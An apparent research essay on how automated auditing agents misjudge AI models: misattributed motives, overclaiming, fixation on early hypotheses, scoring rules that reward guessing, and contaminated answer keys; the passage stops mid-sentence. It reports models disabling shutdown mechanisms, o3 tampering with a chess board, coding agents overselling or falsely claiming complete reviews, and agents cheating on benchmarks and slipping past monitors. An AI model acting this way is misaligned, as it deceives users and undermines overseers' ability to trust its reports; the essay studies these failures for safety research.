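Even when the behaviour is real and common, the auditing agent may misidentify the motive. *Why did my model do that* begins with an imagined coding agent that has put a bug into the code that monitors it. The bug looks like sabotage but could have come from confusion or a mistake, and each cause would need a different remedy. *Model Incrimination* makes the same argument and provides six environments in which models behave in concerning ways, so that researchers can practise working out why.

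One such investigation traced a famous case of apparent self-preservation to unclear instructions. Models solving maths problems had disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even though their instructions said to allow it. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the models were unsure whether to finish the problems or obey the shutdown instruction. When they made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority, the behaviour disappeared. A model that disables its shutdown mechanism because of unclear instructions is still a safety problem, but an auditing agent that reported a drive to survive would have sent the developers looking for the wrong cause.

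Summerfield and colleagues describe a similar overclaim. A model playing an assistant at a car company wrote positive comments about the company's research, as instructed, and later didn't mention this when asked to report unethical requests. The researchers who ran the test called this spontaneous deception, but the model may not have considered the request unethical.

Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating experiments with a harmless story to separate a model's behaviour from the sinister story around it. If a model wavers between finishing a task and allowing its own shutdown, researchers can check whether it also wavers between two desserts when its instructions recommend one and later information favours the other. If it does, conflicting instructions are probably enough to explain both cases. They think some alarming claims survive this kind of scrutiny. In an experiment on cheating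 at chess, the researchers counted unexpected moves, which could just be bad play, as possible cheating. But OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that it often cheated.

Innocent explanations can be overclaimed too. *Why did my model do that* attributed o3's behaviour in one environment to confusion about what the user wanted. In a later comment on the post, one of its authors called this explanation consistent with the evidence but "far from conclusive", and regretted the wording of the conclusion. The author also warned against asking a model to explain its past behaviour. If researchers gave o3 another model's transcript and said it was o3's own, o3 might produce plenty of deceptive reasoning that had nothing to do with how it had behaved.

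### Scores and severity

An auditing agent can also overclaim by concluding that a model is dangerous because it scored worse than others. Petri's scores can rank two models that went through the same scenarios, but a high score doesn't show that either would do serious harm. Using only the highest-scoring transcripts raises the average, and people have found warning signs in benign models too. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish a model's propensity to try something from its capability to succeed. A finding that a model is dangerous needs evidence of both, which the scores may not provide.

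The threshold for counting a behaviour can change a result just as much. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and some from Transluce's own work. Claude Opus 5 judged whether each session contained "overselling", in which the agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the record supports. It found overselling in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions, but severe overselling in only 1.8%. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 5.7% and 0.1%.

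In one of the milder cases, an agent listed a new link in a website's sidebar under "Verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent could not see it. In a severe case, a broken tool returned empty answers to sixteen questions for the user, and the agent saved decisions that the user had never made. The statement "agents oversold their work in a third of sessions" would be accurate, but many readers would probably imagine cases like the second one.

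Even comparisons between models can mislead. The judge flagged overselling in 62.2% of 37 sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17.4% of 46 sessions with Claude Opus 4.7, but these samples are small, and Transluce warns that people used the models for different tasks. Ryan Greenblatt, whose description of similar behaviour inspired the study, similarly notes in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that he often gives agents very difficult or hard-to-check tasks. He expects this to make the problem more common and more visible for him than for most users.

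### Agents' accounts of their own work

The coding agents in these sessions weren't auditing other models, but their overselling is evidence about how agents describe their own work, which auditing agents also have to do. If an auditing agent writes that it "reviewed all transcripts and found no sign of sabotage" but didn't review them all, its report is weak evidence that there was no sabotage.

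*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested claims of this kind more directly. The researchers asked agents running on twelve models to review collections of files, for example to check a payments service before release. Each collection fit in the model's context and contained one to four planted defects. The researchers then compared each agent's final account with the record of what it had opened. They leniently counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

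In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent still missed at least one file completely. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that covered every file. Agents that admitted their gaps missed 76.8%.

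These percentages can't be carried over to audits. Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios, and made them demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They warn against generalising the rates to all agentic tasks. But reading a folder of transcripts is quite similar to reading a folder of code, and an auditing agent has the same opportunity to skip some of it and describe the work as complete.

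Dividing the reading among several agents, as large audits often do, seems to help with only part of the problem. In a separate experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, helper agents that do part of the work and report back. Requiring them led to more complete reviews. But when a review with subagents was still incomplete, the final account hid the gap in 83 to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

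## Fixation on early and familiar hypotheses

An auditing agent can read every transcript and quote them all accurately but still spend the whole audit on the wrong hypothesis. Sometimes it forms a hypothesis in the first few exchanges and keeps testing variations of it, whatever the target model replies. It also sometimes focuses on a familiar fault, either because researchers have written a lot about it or because the output of one of its tools has just suggested it.

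Repeating the audit helps to distinguish fixation on an early hypothesis from fixation on a familiar one. Suppose a target gives worse advice to users who write in broken English. One run might start with a careless reply about tax and investigate only tax advice, while another starts with a question about a rash and investigates only medical advice. These early guesses depend on chance, so they vary between runs, and more runs are a good way to correct for them. If run after run reports that the target tells users what they want to hear, the agent probably started with that hypothesis. More runs are a poor remedy in that case because the agent will start each of them with the same hypothesis.

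### Pooling many runs

Anthropic's investigator agent fixated on early hypotheses in the Marks game, where the auditor has to find the single motive behind the target's behaviors. The target adds chocolate to recipes, asks for tips and breaks coding conventions, according to Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, which describes a later rerun of the game. Single runs of the investigator succeeded 13% of the time. The rate rose to 42% when Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had an outer agent combine their findings.

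This plausibly helps because the agents don't see each other's guesses, so a wrong guess wastes one run instead of the whole audit. One agent may find the chocolate first, decide that the target promotes chocolate, and look for more desserts, while another finds the requests for tips and suspects greed. The outer agent then gets a list with chocolate, tips and strange code on it. A love of chocolate can't explain the code, so the outer agent has a reason to look for something broader, and it has no earlier guess of its own to defend. This is an interpretation, since the two success rates alone don't show which of these steps made the difference.

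If every run had an independent 13% chance of success, and the outer agent always recognised a correct answer, the chance of solving the game with k runs would be

1 − 0.87^k

That gives 43% for four runs and 75% for ten. Anthropic says "many" agents, so the actual 42% was probably below this ideal. Either the runs made some of the same mistakes or the outer agent sometimes failed to choose the right answer.

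Pooling runs can be nearly useless when the runs share the same mistakes. Two agents could each succeed in 13% of single runs, for example, but with different patterns of success. The first has a 13% chance on every target. The second succeeds 65% of the time on a fifth of the targets, where the fault is of a kind it tends to think of, and never on the rest. With ten pooled runs, the first agent solves 75% of the targets and the second only 20%, and more runs won't help the second. The Marks game has a single target, so its results can't show which agent Anthropic's investigator resembles.

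Pooling also leaves the outer agent with many wrong answers. In AuditBench, the agent with chat alone identified a target's scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs on one version of the model. Each run may submit ten guesses, so pooling those runs would produce as many as 160, including the right one. If nine runs had reported flattery and one the scepticism, an outer agent that counted votes would choose flattery. It would instead have to test the candidates against the target and treat agreement between copies of the same model as weak evidence.

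Using different models should make shared mistakes rarer. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) had language models look for errors in benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems. On one benchmark, the combined reports of five models exactly identified 83.3% of the known problems, compared with 54.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 alone. One problem was missed by all five models. Part of the gain comes from having five reports rather than one, and these percentages don't account for false alarms.

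### Ideas that come from the tools

The best evidence on familiar hypotheses comes from an experiment in which Sheshadri and colleagues gave AuditBench's agent the results of an earlier Petri investigation of the same target. Petri had run its 106 default scenarios three times each, producing roughly 318 transcripts per target, and the researchers kept the 50 that the judge had scored as most concerning and bizarre. The agent could read summaries of these, open the full transcripts and still chat with the target.

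Agents that read the summaries probed the target about a third as often as agents that only had chat. In half of these runs, the agents used their probes to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised. None of the 14 planted behaviours is related to self-preservation. Overall, agents found the planted behaviour in 30.9% of runs with the summaries and 35.5% without them.

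The summaries can't have directly used up the tokens available for probing, because the agent's 25,000-token limit excludes text that its tools return. The agents seem to have accepted Petri's exploration as a substitute for their own. But the experiment doesn't separate the harm done by wrong ideas from the harm done by asking fewer questions.

The summaries did help with some behaviours. Agents that had them recognised a target that defers to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them, perhaps because Petri's longer conversations give the target more chances to defer. But with a target that withholds information from users who might harm animals, the summaries reduced successes from 60 of 64 runs to 37. These two changes almost cancel out, so the overall loss of about 41 runs in 896 comes from the other twelve behaviours.

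As Sheshadri and colleagues point out, Petri's default scenarios don't match the planted behaviours well, because most of them give the target a chance to commit serious sabotage. Selecting the most alarming transcripts probably made the mismatch worse. The experiment shows that an agent may follow a source of hypotheses without checking whether it suits the target. It doesn't show that Petri itself is a bad source, since a different set of scenarios might have improved the agent's results.

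Agents can also settle on a familiar diagnosis when they have the right evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues trained one target to become drastically more peppy as a conversation goes on. The Petri summaries described the escalating enthusiasm directly, but agents read it as sycophancy and missed the behaviour. A simple comparison could have separated the two, but an agent that already considers sycophancy confirmed has no reason to run it. Sycophancy should appear in the first reply to a user with a bad idea, because it depends on what the user wants to hear. The planted behaviour depends on the length of the conversation, so it should appear even after a dozen neutral questions about boiling eggs.

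In another case, the agent failed to find a specific diagnosis, rather than settling on a wrong one. The target hardcodes test cases. When it can't solve a programming problem, it writes code that only returns the answers the tests expect, and presents this as a complete solution. The agent had a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into components and gives each a short description. Some descriptions mentioned the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which are closely related to the behaviour. But the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code. To see the behaviour, it would have had to give the target an impossible problem together with its tests.

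The same tool worked much better on the target that is sceptical of AI regulation, raising success from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16. For this target, the descriptions mentioned AI governance, and the agents asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. The tool may have helped more here because agents can turn a topic into a question almost word for word, whereas hardcoding appears only in a situation that they have to think up.

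One remedy is to leave fewer choices to the agent. In AuditBench, the agent made little use of tools that required imagination. It never used the option to have the target continue raw text in two thirds of the runs where it was available. When it could write the opening words of the target's reply, it often chose words the target would probably have said anyway. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built versions of the tools in which a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and the agent gets all the replies. The agent succeeded in about 35% of runs with the ordinary versions of the three tools and in 52 to 58% with the expanded versions.

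The gain could come from the variety of the prompts or from their number. It was concentrated in targets trained on documents about their own behaviour, and largely disappeared for the transcript-trained targets that had learned through KTO not to confess. No tool raised the success rate on those targets by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone. The agent can also give the second model a hint about what to look for, which could reintroduce the hypothesis the agent already favours.

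### Stronger investigators

All of these AuditBench results come from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is no longer recent. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap between what tools reveal and what agents do with it may narrow as agents become more capable. This is plausible because a better model should more easily think of the impossible programming problem. However, later studies have mostly tested other things.

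Some studies tested better tools. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains small add-ons that make a model report behaviours it has learned. These outperformed the other tools on AuditBench, but the test used the benchmark's standard investigator. The rerun of the Marks game, published on Anthropic's interpretability site Transformer Circuits Thread, gave agents a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. Agents with this tool found the root cause more often than agents without it, and did so without access to the training data. These results don't show whether the agents had become better at revising their hypotheses, because a tool that nearly gives the answer leaves less room for fixation.

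*how good are slop vestigators*, a September 2026 post, tested much stronger models on a different task. The researchers gave twelve models the logs of a German wiki that OpenAI agents had used as a message board, and scored the models' reports largely by how many of 38 findings from a human investigation they contained. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, 51.5%, although Claude Opus 4.8 took over during some runs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% with ten minutes and 48.6% with two hours. But GPT-6 Astra and Muse Spark 1.3 did worse with two hours than with thirty minutes. These drops may be noise, since each figure comes from three runs, but extra time doesn't reliably lead an agent to look elsewhere.

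In the same test, OpenAI's models often concluded that a swarm of AI agents might have written the messages, but they were much less likely than other models to attribute the swarm to an AI lab. Loyalty to OpenAI doesn't seem to explain this, because the OpenAI models still did worse than the others when the researchers changed the names in the logs so that the swarm seemed to come from Anthropic, and there was no statistically significant bias towards either lab. The models may have been cautious about naming a company without proof. Whatever the cause, if someone pooled ten investigations by OpenAI models, most of them would probably have the same omission.

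Examples of known faults can even make a stronger model worse at finding faults. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) tested monitors, which are language models that check other agents' transcripts for misbehaviour. The transcripts came from impossible coding tasks, which an agent can pass only by cheating. Adding six examples of such cheating to the monitors' instructions helped GPT-4.1 slightly, but GPT-5.4-mini's detection rate fell from 86% of the cheating runs to 58%, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the honest runs.

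Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have anchored the stronger model on specific patterns and kept it from using its own broader reasoning. The examples came from the same benchmark as the test, so the drop is more surprising and the explanation less certain. The experiment also tested monitors that read finished transcripts, not agents that choose what to ask. The result is still a reason to doubt that capability alone will prevent fixation.

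*Audit tools of the trade* (2026), which used newer models, GPT-5.6 and Grok, as auditing agents, found that what an agent elicits from a target can still depend on the context it is given, such as whether it has a real codebase to work from. This is evidence of sensitivity to context, but only indirect evidence of fixation.

### Searching for what is unusual

Another approach is to start from differences in behaviour instead of a list of known faults. Zhong and colleagues give an example of what such a list can miss. In SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix known software bugs, some agents copied the correct fix from the project's version history. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 one such action, the model called it "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem only after they gave it a report describing the exploit.

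Their tool, Hodoscope, compares groups of transcripts, such as those of several models on the same benchmark, and shows a person where one group stands out. It first splits the transcripts into single actions, such as one command. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the apparent reason, and leaves out the names of files and projects. Two agents that search for a function in different projects should therefore get nearly the same summary. A second model converts the summaries into lists of numbers, and an algorithm uses these to place similar actions close together on a two-dimensional map. For each point on the map, Hodoscope then calculates

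difference = density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

where density means how closely the actions crowd around that point. High values mark things that one group does unusually often. A person then clicks on some of these actions, reads them and decides whether they are a problem. An action can stand out even if its summary sounds innocent, because the calculation depends on how common it is in each group.

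This led to the discovery of a loophole in Commit0, a benchmark that removes the code from a software library and asks agents to write it again. On the map, MiniMax-M2.5 had a distinct cluster of actions involving the version history, where the benchmark's developers had left the original code, and the model was copying it. After the developers closed the loophole, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

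Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions a reviewer has to read before reaching the first confirmed case of cheating. On Commit0, it came up at about the first action in Hodoscope's suggested order and about the sixth in random order. The corresponding figures were about the fourth and 91st on the impossible coding tasks, and about the third and 29th on SWE-bench. These figures assume that the reviewer is already looking at the right group, so someone who had to check five models in turn would need to read more. They also don't measure how many kinds of misbehaviour a reviewer would eventually find.

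The method needs a suitable comparison. A developer could compare a new model with its predecessor on the same scenarios, but a fault that both models share would barely show up. A fault that occurs in only one or two transcripts may not form a visible cluster, and many clusters reflect only a different way of working. Hodoscope also sorts only transcripts that already exist, so if an auditing agent has staged nothing but opportunities for sabotage, the map is unlikely to reveal that the target favours Anthropic researchers.

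*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, presents Meerkat, a system that leaves more of the search to an agent. Meerkat still depends on a category, because it needs a description of the problem, such as "model answers cannot be combined to do harm", but it doesn't need examples or a fixed procedure. It first groups the transcripts into clusters and sub-clusters by similarity. An agent then explores the clusters, compares transcripts, and returns a verdict, a suspicion score for each transcript and the sets of transcripts that together break the rule. For example, separate conversations about encrypting files, a payment demand and recovery instructions may each look harmless but together make up a ransomware attack.

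Meerkat found cheating in public benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, the top-ranked entry had given its agent files containing the answers to some tasks. When Stein and colleagues replaced the affected results with those of the next-best entry using the same model, the score fell from 81.8% to 71.7%, which would have put the entry in 14th place. In CyBench, a set of hacking challenges, they found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs, about four times as much as earlier audits had found. They confirmed these incidents by hand, but nobody has a full list of the cheating in either benchmark, so Meerkat's recall on them is unknown.

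On harder cases with known answers, where six harmful conversations were scattered among about 600, one version of the Meerkat agent ranked conversations with an average precision of 0.14 for biological misuse. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.01, so this is far better than chance, but a reader working down the list would still meet many innocent conversations.

Repeated runs on one cyberattack case of the same size tended to either succeed or fail outright. The failed runs typically did worse than guessing, ranking harmful conversations below innocent ones more often than not. This would be expected if an agent picked the wrong cluster early and stayed with it, though Stein and colleagues didn't test this explanation. With about 13 times as much reasoning, the share of successful runs rose from one in ten to five in ten. The researchers judged success by checking runs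 against the known answer, but a reader with ten conflicting reports from a real audit would have to work out which to believe.

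## Scoring rules that reward guessing

Whenever a scoring rule gives credit for correct findings and does not penalize false ones, an agent that pads its report with weak guesses can outscore one that reports only what it has evidence for. This can happen even if neither agent knows how the scoring works.

### Ten guesses per target

AuditBench's judge gives a single 1 or 0 to an agent's whole list of up to ten predictions. Sheshadri and colleagues instruct the judge to reject vague predictions, but one good prediction makes the run a success even if all the others are wrong.

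Suppose an agent has learned nothing about the target and makes ten guesses, each with a 5% chance of being right. If the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

The agent would succeed in 40% of runs, although on average 9.5 of its ten findings would be false. Real guesses are rarely independent. Ten rewordings of the same guess together have only a 5% chance of success, while ten mutually exclusive guesses have a 50% chance, because the target has one planted behaviour and the chances add up. An agent that knows nothing therefore does best by spreading its guesses widely.

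The real agent did not succeed by guesswork alone. A fixed list of guesses would do equally well on all four versions of a planted behaviour, but the agent's success rate varied widely with the training recipe. Some of its successes may still be lucky. Having the agent submit ten predictions without access to the target could provide an estimate of how many.

Guessing can also change which agent looks better. Suppose a cautious agent finds solid evidence in 30% of its runs, reports one finding in each of those with 90% accuracy, and reports nothing in the rest. A bold agent finds the same evidence but always fills its remaining slots with independent guesses that each have a 5% chance of being right. The cautious agent succeeds in 27% of runs with 90% precision, while the bold one succeeds in 56% with about 8% precision. A developer who picked the agent with the higher success rate would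 choose the bold one, even if nobody had tried to game the test.

AuditBench's instructions also encourage long lists. They tell the agent to finish with close to the maximum number of plausible candidates if the evidence supports that many, and to keep the weaker ones with a note about their uncertainty. Automated messages tell it to keep searching even if it is certain it has found the behaviour. The agent may submit fewer than ten predictions, and the instructions warn it not to claim high confidence without strong evidence, but the judge's prompt doesn't mention confidence. In a simpler test of the tools, Claude Haiku 4.5 reads only a tool's output and fills in a form with ten slots ranked by likelihood, with no option to give fewer predictions.

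The rule is reasonable for comparing tools, which is what Sheshadri and colleagues built the benchmark to do. Agents with different tools get the same ten guesses on the same 56 targets, so luck should help them all about equally. Luck can hardly explain why success rose from 35.5% with chat alone to 58.0% when a second model wrote many text openings for the target to continue. Ten guesses also let an agent report a fault that nobody planted and still have guesses left for the planted one. When the researchers checked three retrained targets, they found that the models sometimes invented facts, such as a parameter count for the fictitious assistant. An agent with only one guess might correctly report this and fail.

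But the rule can hide differences in how useful tools are. If a tool helps the agent rule out nine wrong candidates and keep the right one, the score stays the same, even though the report is far more useful.

The success rate also doesn't measure precision. A rate of 58% could come from reports with a single finding each or from reports in which nine findings out of ten are false. The scan that Sheshadri and colleagues ran for unplanted behaviour hints at what some of the other findings might be like. Apart from the effects of the training bug, the behaviours it flagged recurred in under 1% of about 17,000 new samples, and the researchers suspect that many were rare accidents of sampling. An agent that reported one of these would have a genuine quotation but no evidence of a tendency. The scan covered transcripts rather than the submitted predictions, so it doesn't measure precision either.

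### A price for false findings

Ordinary tests of language models have the same weakness. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that it helps explain why models still state falsehoods with confidence. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. If developers train and select models for such scores, they will tend to get models that guess. Like the bold agent above, a model that guesses whenever it is unsure ranks higher in their example than a similar model that always signals its uncertainty.

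They add that giving a model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing can still raise the score when the search fails. The same should be true of an auditing agent whose probes find nothing. But their argument is about which strategy scores best, and they don't measure how much of the models' guessing comes from grading. They also attribute part of the problem to an earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text and will get some facts wrong even if the text contains no errors.

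A penalty for false findings changes the best strategy. Suppose that a correct finding earns 1 point, a false one loses L points, and silence earns 0. If the agent thinks a finding has probability p of being correct, reporting it earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L

This is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With L = 3, the agent should report a finding only if it is more than 75% confident. The ten 5% guesses would lose 2.8 points each on average, or 28 points in total. With L = 0, as in AuditBench, the threshold is zero and every guess is worth making.

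Kalai and colleagues propose the same rule in reverse. The tester chooses a confidence threshold t, sets the penalty at t/(1 − t), and states both in the question. (They give a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula yields 3.) Some school and university entrance exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have long deducted marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty in the instructions because a model can't sensibly decide when to answer without it. A tester could also run the same agent at several thresholds and check whether it makes fewer errors as the threshold rises. Instructions alone may not be enough, though. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

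How confident an agent should be before reporting a finding depends on what is at stake. False findings of excessive flattery and sabotage both waste a reviewer's time, but missing a saboteur is much worse than missing a flatterer. If a correct finding earns V points instead of 1, the confidence threshold becomes L/(V + L). With L = 3, an agent should report flattery (worth 1 point) only above 75% confidence, but sabotage (worth 20 points) above about 13%. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors as equally serious.

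Penalties for false findings also have problems. A badly overconfident agent will keep reporting false findings, even though they lower its score. The judge also has to know which findings are false. If AuditBench deducted points for every prediction that didn't match the planted behaviour, an agent would lose points for correctly reporting a fault that nobody had planted. Penalizing false claims also doesn't discourage an agent from inventing evidence for true claims.

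Another option is to let the agent report weak candidates but score the confidence it attaches to them. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a training method that does this for models that answer questions. The method adds a Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). If the reward is 1 for a correct answer minus this squared gap, a model that honestly states a confidence of p earns on average

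p − p × (1 − p) = p²

A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns an average of 0.0025 points if it is labelled as 5%, and loses about 0.72 if it is labelled as 90%. This scoring rule might suit audits better than a fixed penalty, because a reader may want to know about a 5% suspicion of sabotage as long as the report doesn't present it as a discovery. AuditBench's agent already has to write down its confidence in each candidate, so the main change would be to have it state that confidence as a number. The method's developers report better accuracy and better-calibrated confidence, but they were training models to answer questions, not to audit other models.

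### Published research as the answer key

A test that allows only one guess can also favour unsupported findings if the answer is easy to remember or infer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a test of an agent that explains how language models work internally. Like an auditing agent, it forms hypotheses, runs experiments with tools and writes up a conclusion, though it doesn't look for misbehaviour. The researchers compare its conclusion with a known answer.

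The answers came from published studies of circuits, which are sets of components inside a model that together perform a task. In the best-known example, the small model GPT-2 has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Most of the components are attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. According to the original study, some heads detect that John's name occurs twice, others suppress attention to it, and "name mover" heads copy Mary's name to the end. Haklay and colleagues used this task in two models. Their four other tasks were continuing a range of years, completing acronyms, recalling the colour of an object, and remembering which box contains what. The six circuits had between 8 and 64 components.

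The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 example prompts and analysed one component at a time. It could see which words a head attends to and which words the component's output makes more likely. It could also replace that output with the component's output on a different prompt and see how the model's prediction changed. After each round, it wrote down several hypotheses and designed the next experiments. It averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component. Claude then grouped the components by function.

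GPT-5, acting as a judge, matched each explanation to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. The agent got credit if that description was for the group where the human researchers had placed the component. Haklay and colleagues also compared the agent's groups with the published ones without using the judge.

By these measures, the agent came reasonably close to the human researchers, though not consistently. A much simpler "one-shot" baseline did about as well. In it, Claude received a fixed set of results from ten prompts and wrote its explanation in a single pass, without designing any experiments. Either the agent's own experiments added little to its conclusions or the scoring didn't measure what they added. Haklay and colleagues emphasise that the agent did useful work that the scores didn't reflect, such as checking whether a head that picks out people would also pick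 out companies. That is good research practice, but the results don't show that it made the explanations more accurate.

The matching was also rather lenient. The task about years has only two published descriptions, so a judge matching at random would be right about half the time. In the task about boxes, the human researchers assigned 40 of the 64 heads to the group that fetches the correct object, so an agent that gave this explanation for every head would be right for 62.5% of them. Unsupported additions did not lower the score. When explaining one name mover head, the agent said that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense" because human interactions are reciprocal. None of its tools could have tested this, but the judge only had to decide which published description was the closest match.

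Claude also knew some of the answers already. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the circuit for Mary and John, without experimental results or web access, it listed the heads by number and described what they do. The answer they print correctly places all 16 heads from five of the six published groups, but wrongly adds two heads to one group. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered parts of the circuit.

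This would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned during its analyses that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the original study's terms. The scores didn't reveal it either, since both systems fell short of a perfect score on a circuit that Claude could largely recite. On the task about boxes, Claude said that it didn't know the study, but it often guessed a mechanism much like the published one. Researchers have documented only a few kinds of circuits in detail, so a model trained on that research can make a good guess without running an experiment.

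To find out whether Claude was relying on memory, the researchers gradually replaced the experimental results for the Mary-and-John task with noise. They shuffled each set of results and mixed it with the original:

result shown = (1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

Both systems did much worse once α exceeded 0.7, so memory alone can't explain their scores. If Claude had ignored the evidence, its score would have stayed high even at α = 1, where only noise remains. Below 0.7, the noise made little difference. Claude may have filled the gaps from memory or still recognised the pattern. The second explanation is plausible because a real pattern recurs in the same place across many prompts, while shuffled values appear in different places each time.

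Some of the published answers were doubtful. In one of the two models that perform the Mary-and-John task, the human researchers had classified head 2.6 as a "previous-token" head, which attends to the word (or piece of a word) just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't show this consistently. Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label may still be right, since the original study was about one specific task and 42% is a strong tendency. But an agent could lose credit for accurately describing the head as inconsistent, while one that repeated the published label would be marked correct.

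The box task has a similar problem. Haklay and colleagues ran three checks on 500 examples and found that several supposed object-fetching heads didn't behave as described. When an answer key contains errors, an agent may score low because it was wrong or because it noticed something the human researchers had missed.

### Swapping components

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answers. If two heads do the same job, exchanging them should barely change the model's predictions. The researchers swap the weights that determine where each head attends and, separately, the weights that determine what each head passes on. After each swap, they use the Jensen–Shannon distance to measure how far the model's next-word predictions have shifted. The average of the two shifts is the distance between the heads.

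They can then check whether the heads in a group really are alike. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its own group, and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's silhouette score is

(b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

It ranges from −1, for a head that seems to belong in another group, to 1, for a head that fits its own group perfectly. Haklay and colleagues averaged these scores over all heads in five of the tasks:

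| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent (mean) | One-shot (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping on every task, so they found some real structure. But they mostly fell short of the published groups, and the agent again had no clear advantage over the baseline. Groupings with higher silhouette scores also tended to agree more closely with the published ones in four of the five tasks, but there was practically no relationship in Pythia-160M.

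This test is harder to pass from memory if the circuit is new, because the answer comes from the model's behaviour. But it evaluates only the groups, so an agent could sort the heads perfectly, describe every group wrongly and still get a perfect score. The published groups for the colour task score only 0.02, and it's unclear whether those groups are poor or the measure doesn't work well on that task. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept that doesn't solve all the problems they found. The test also has no obvious equivalent for a claim such as "this model flatters its users", which is about behaviour rather than which parts of a model are interchangeable.

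### Developing and testing on the same target

Developers can also fit an agent to the answers while building it, so Anthropic is cautious about its investigator's results on the Marks game. Anthropic calls this problem "dev/test contamination" and says it took measures against overfitting, which means fitting the agent too closely to one example.

Part of the danger is that luck can inflate an agent's measured success rate. Suppose that developers try five versions of an agent, each of which would win 13% of games in the long run. They run each version 30 times and keep the one with the most wins. On average, that version will have won about 20% of its runs, although it is no better than the others. This example is hypothetical, and Anthropic's success rates may not contain this error. New runs of the chosen version would correct the error.

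To learn whether the agent's instructions and tools suit one target unusually well, developers have to test it on a target that played no part in its development, because new runs on the original target wouldn't reveal this. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning the Marks game, in which the researchers had planted training documents about the flaws that the target exploits. Developers who refined their agent on this game might teach it to rely on such a search, which would be much less useful if a fault had no clear source in the training data.

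AuditBench has this problem to a lesser degree. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 targets, choosing settings such as steering strength to work well on them, and the overall success rates include these 12. This may raise the results for some tools a little, but it probably doesn't explain the largest gain. On document-trained targets, the expanded text-completion tool led to success in 86.6% of runs when the targets had been trained not to confess with supervised fine-tuning, and in 82.6% when they had been trained with KTO, which was not used on any of the 12 development targets. The KTO targets do share six behaviours with the development targets, so a stricter comparison would leave out all 24 targets with those behaviours. Readers can make that comparison because the paper gives every tool's success rate on every target.

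## Optimising for the grader

A scoring rule that doesn't penalise wrong answers favours guessers, even when nobody is trying to raise the score. When someone is trying, a better rule solves only part of the problem, because judge models, benchmarks and human graders all make mistakes, and a search for high scores also finds the cases where the grader is wrong. A developer might search this way by keeping only the highest-scoring findings, or by training an auditing agent to earn high scores. An agent can also do it during a task by working out what its grader rewards.

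### Keeping the highest score

Suppose a judge scores 1,000 findings for severity and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Each score has two parts:

score = truth + error

where truth is the real severity and error is the judge's mistake about it. Assume that both follow independent normal distributions (bell curves) with an average of 0. If both have a variance of 1, the highest of the 1,000 scores will be about 4.6 on average, but the true severity of that finding will average only about 2.3. Half of its lead comes from the judge's mistake. In general, for normal distributions,

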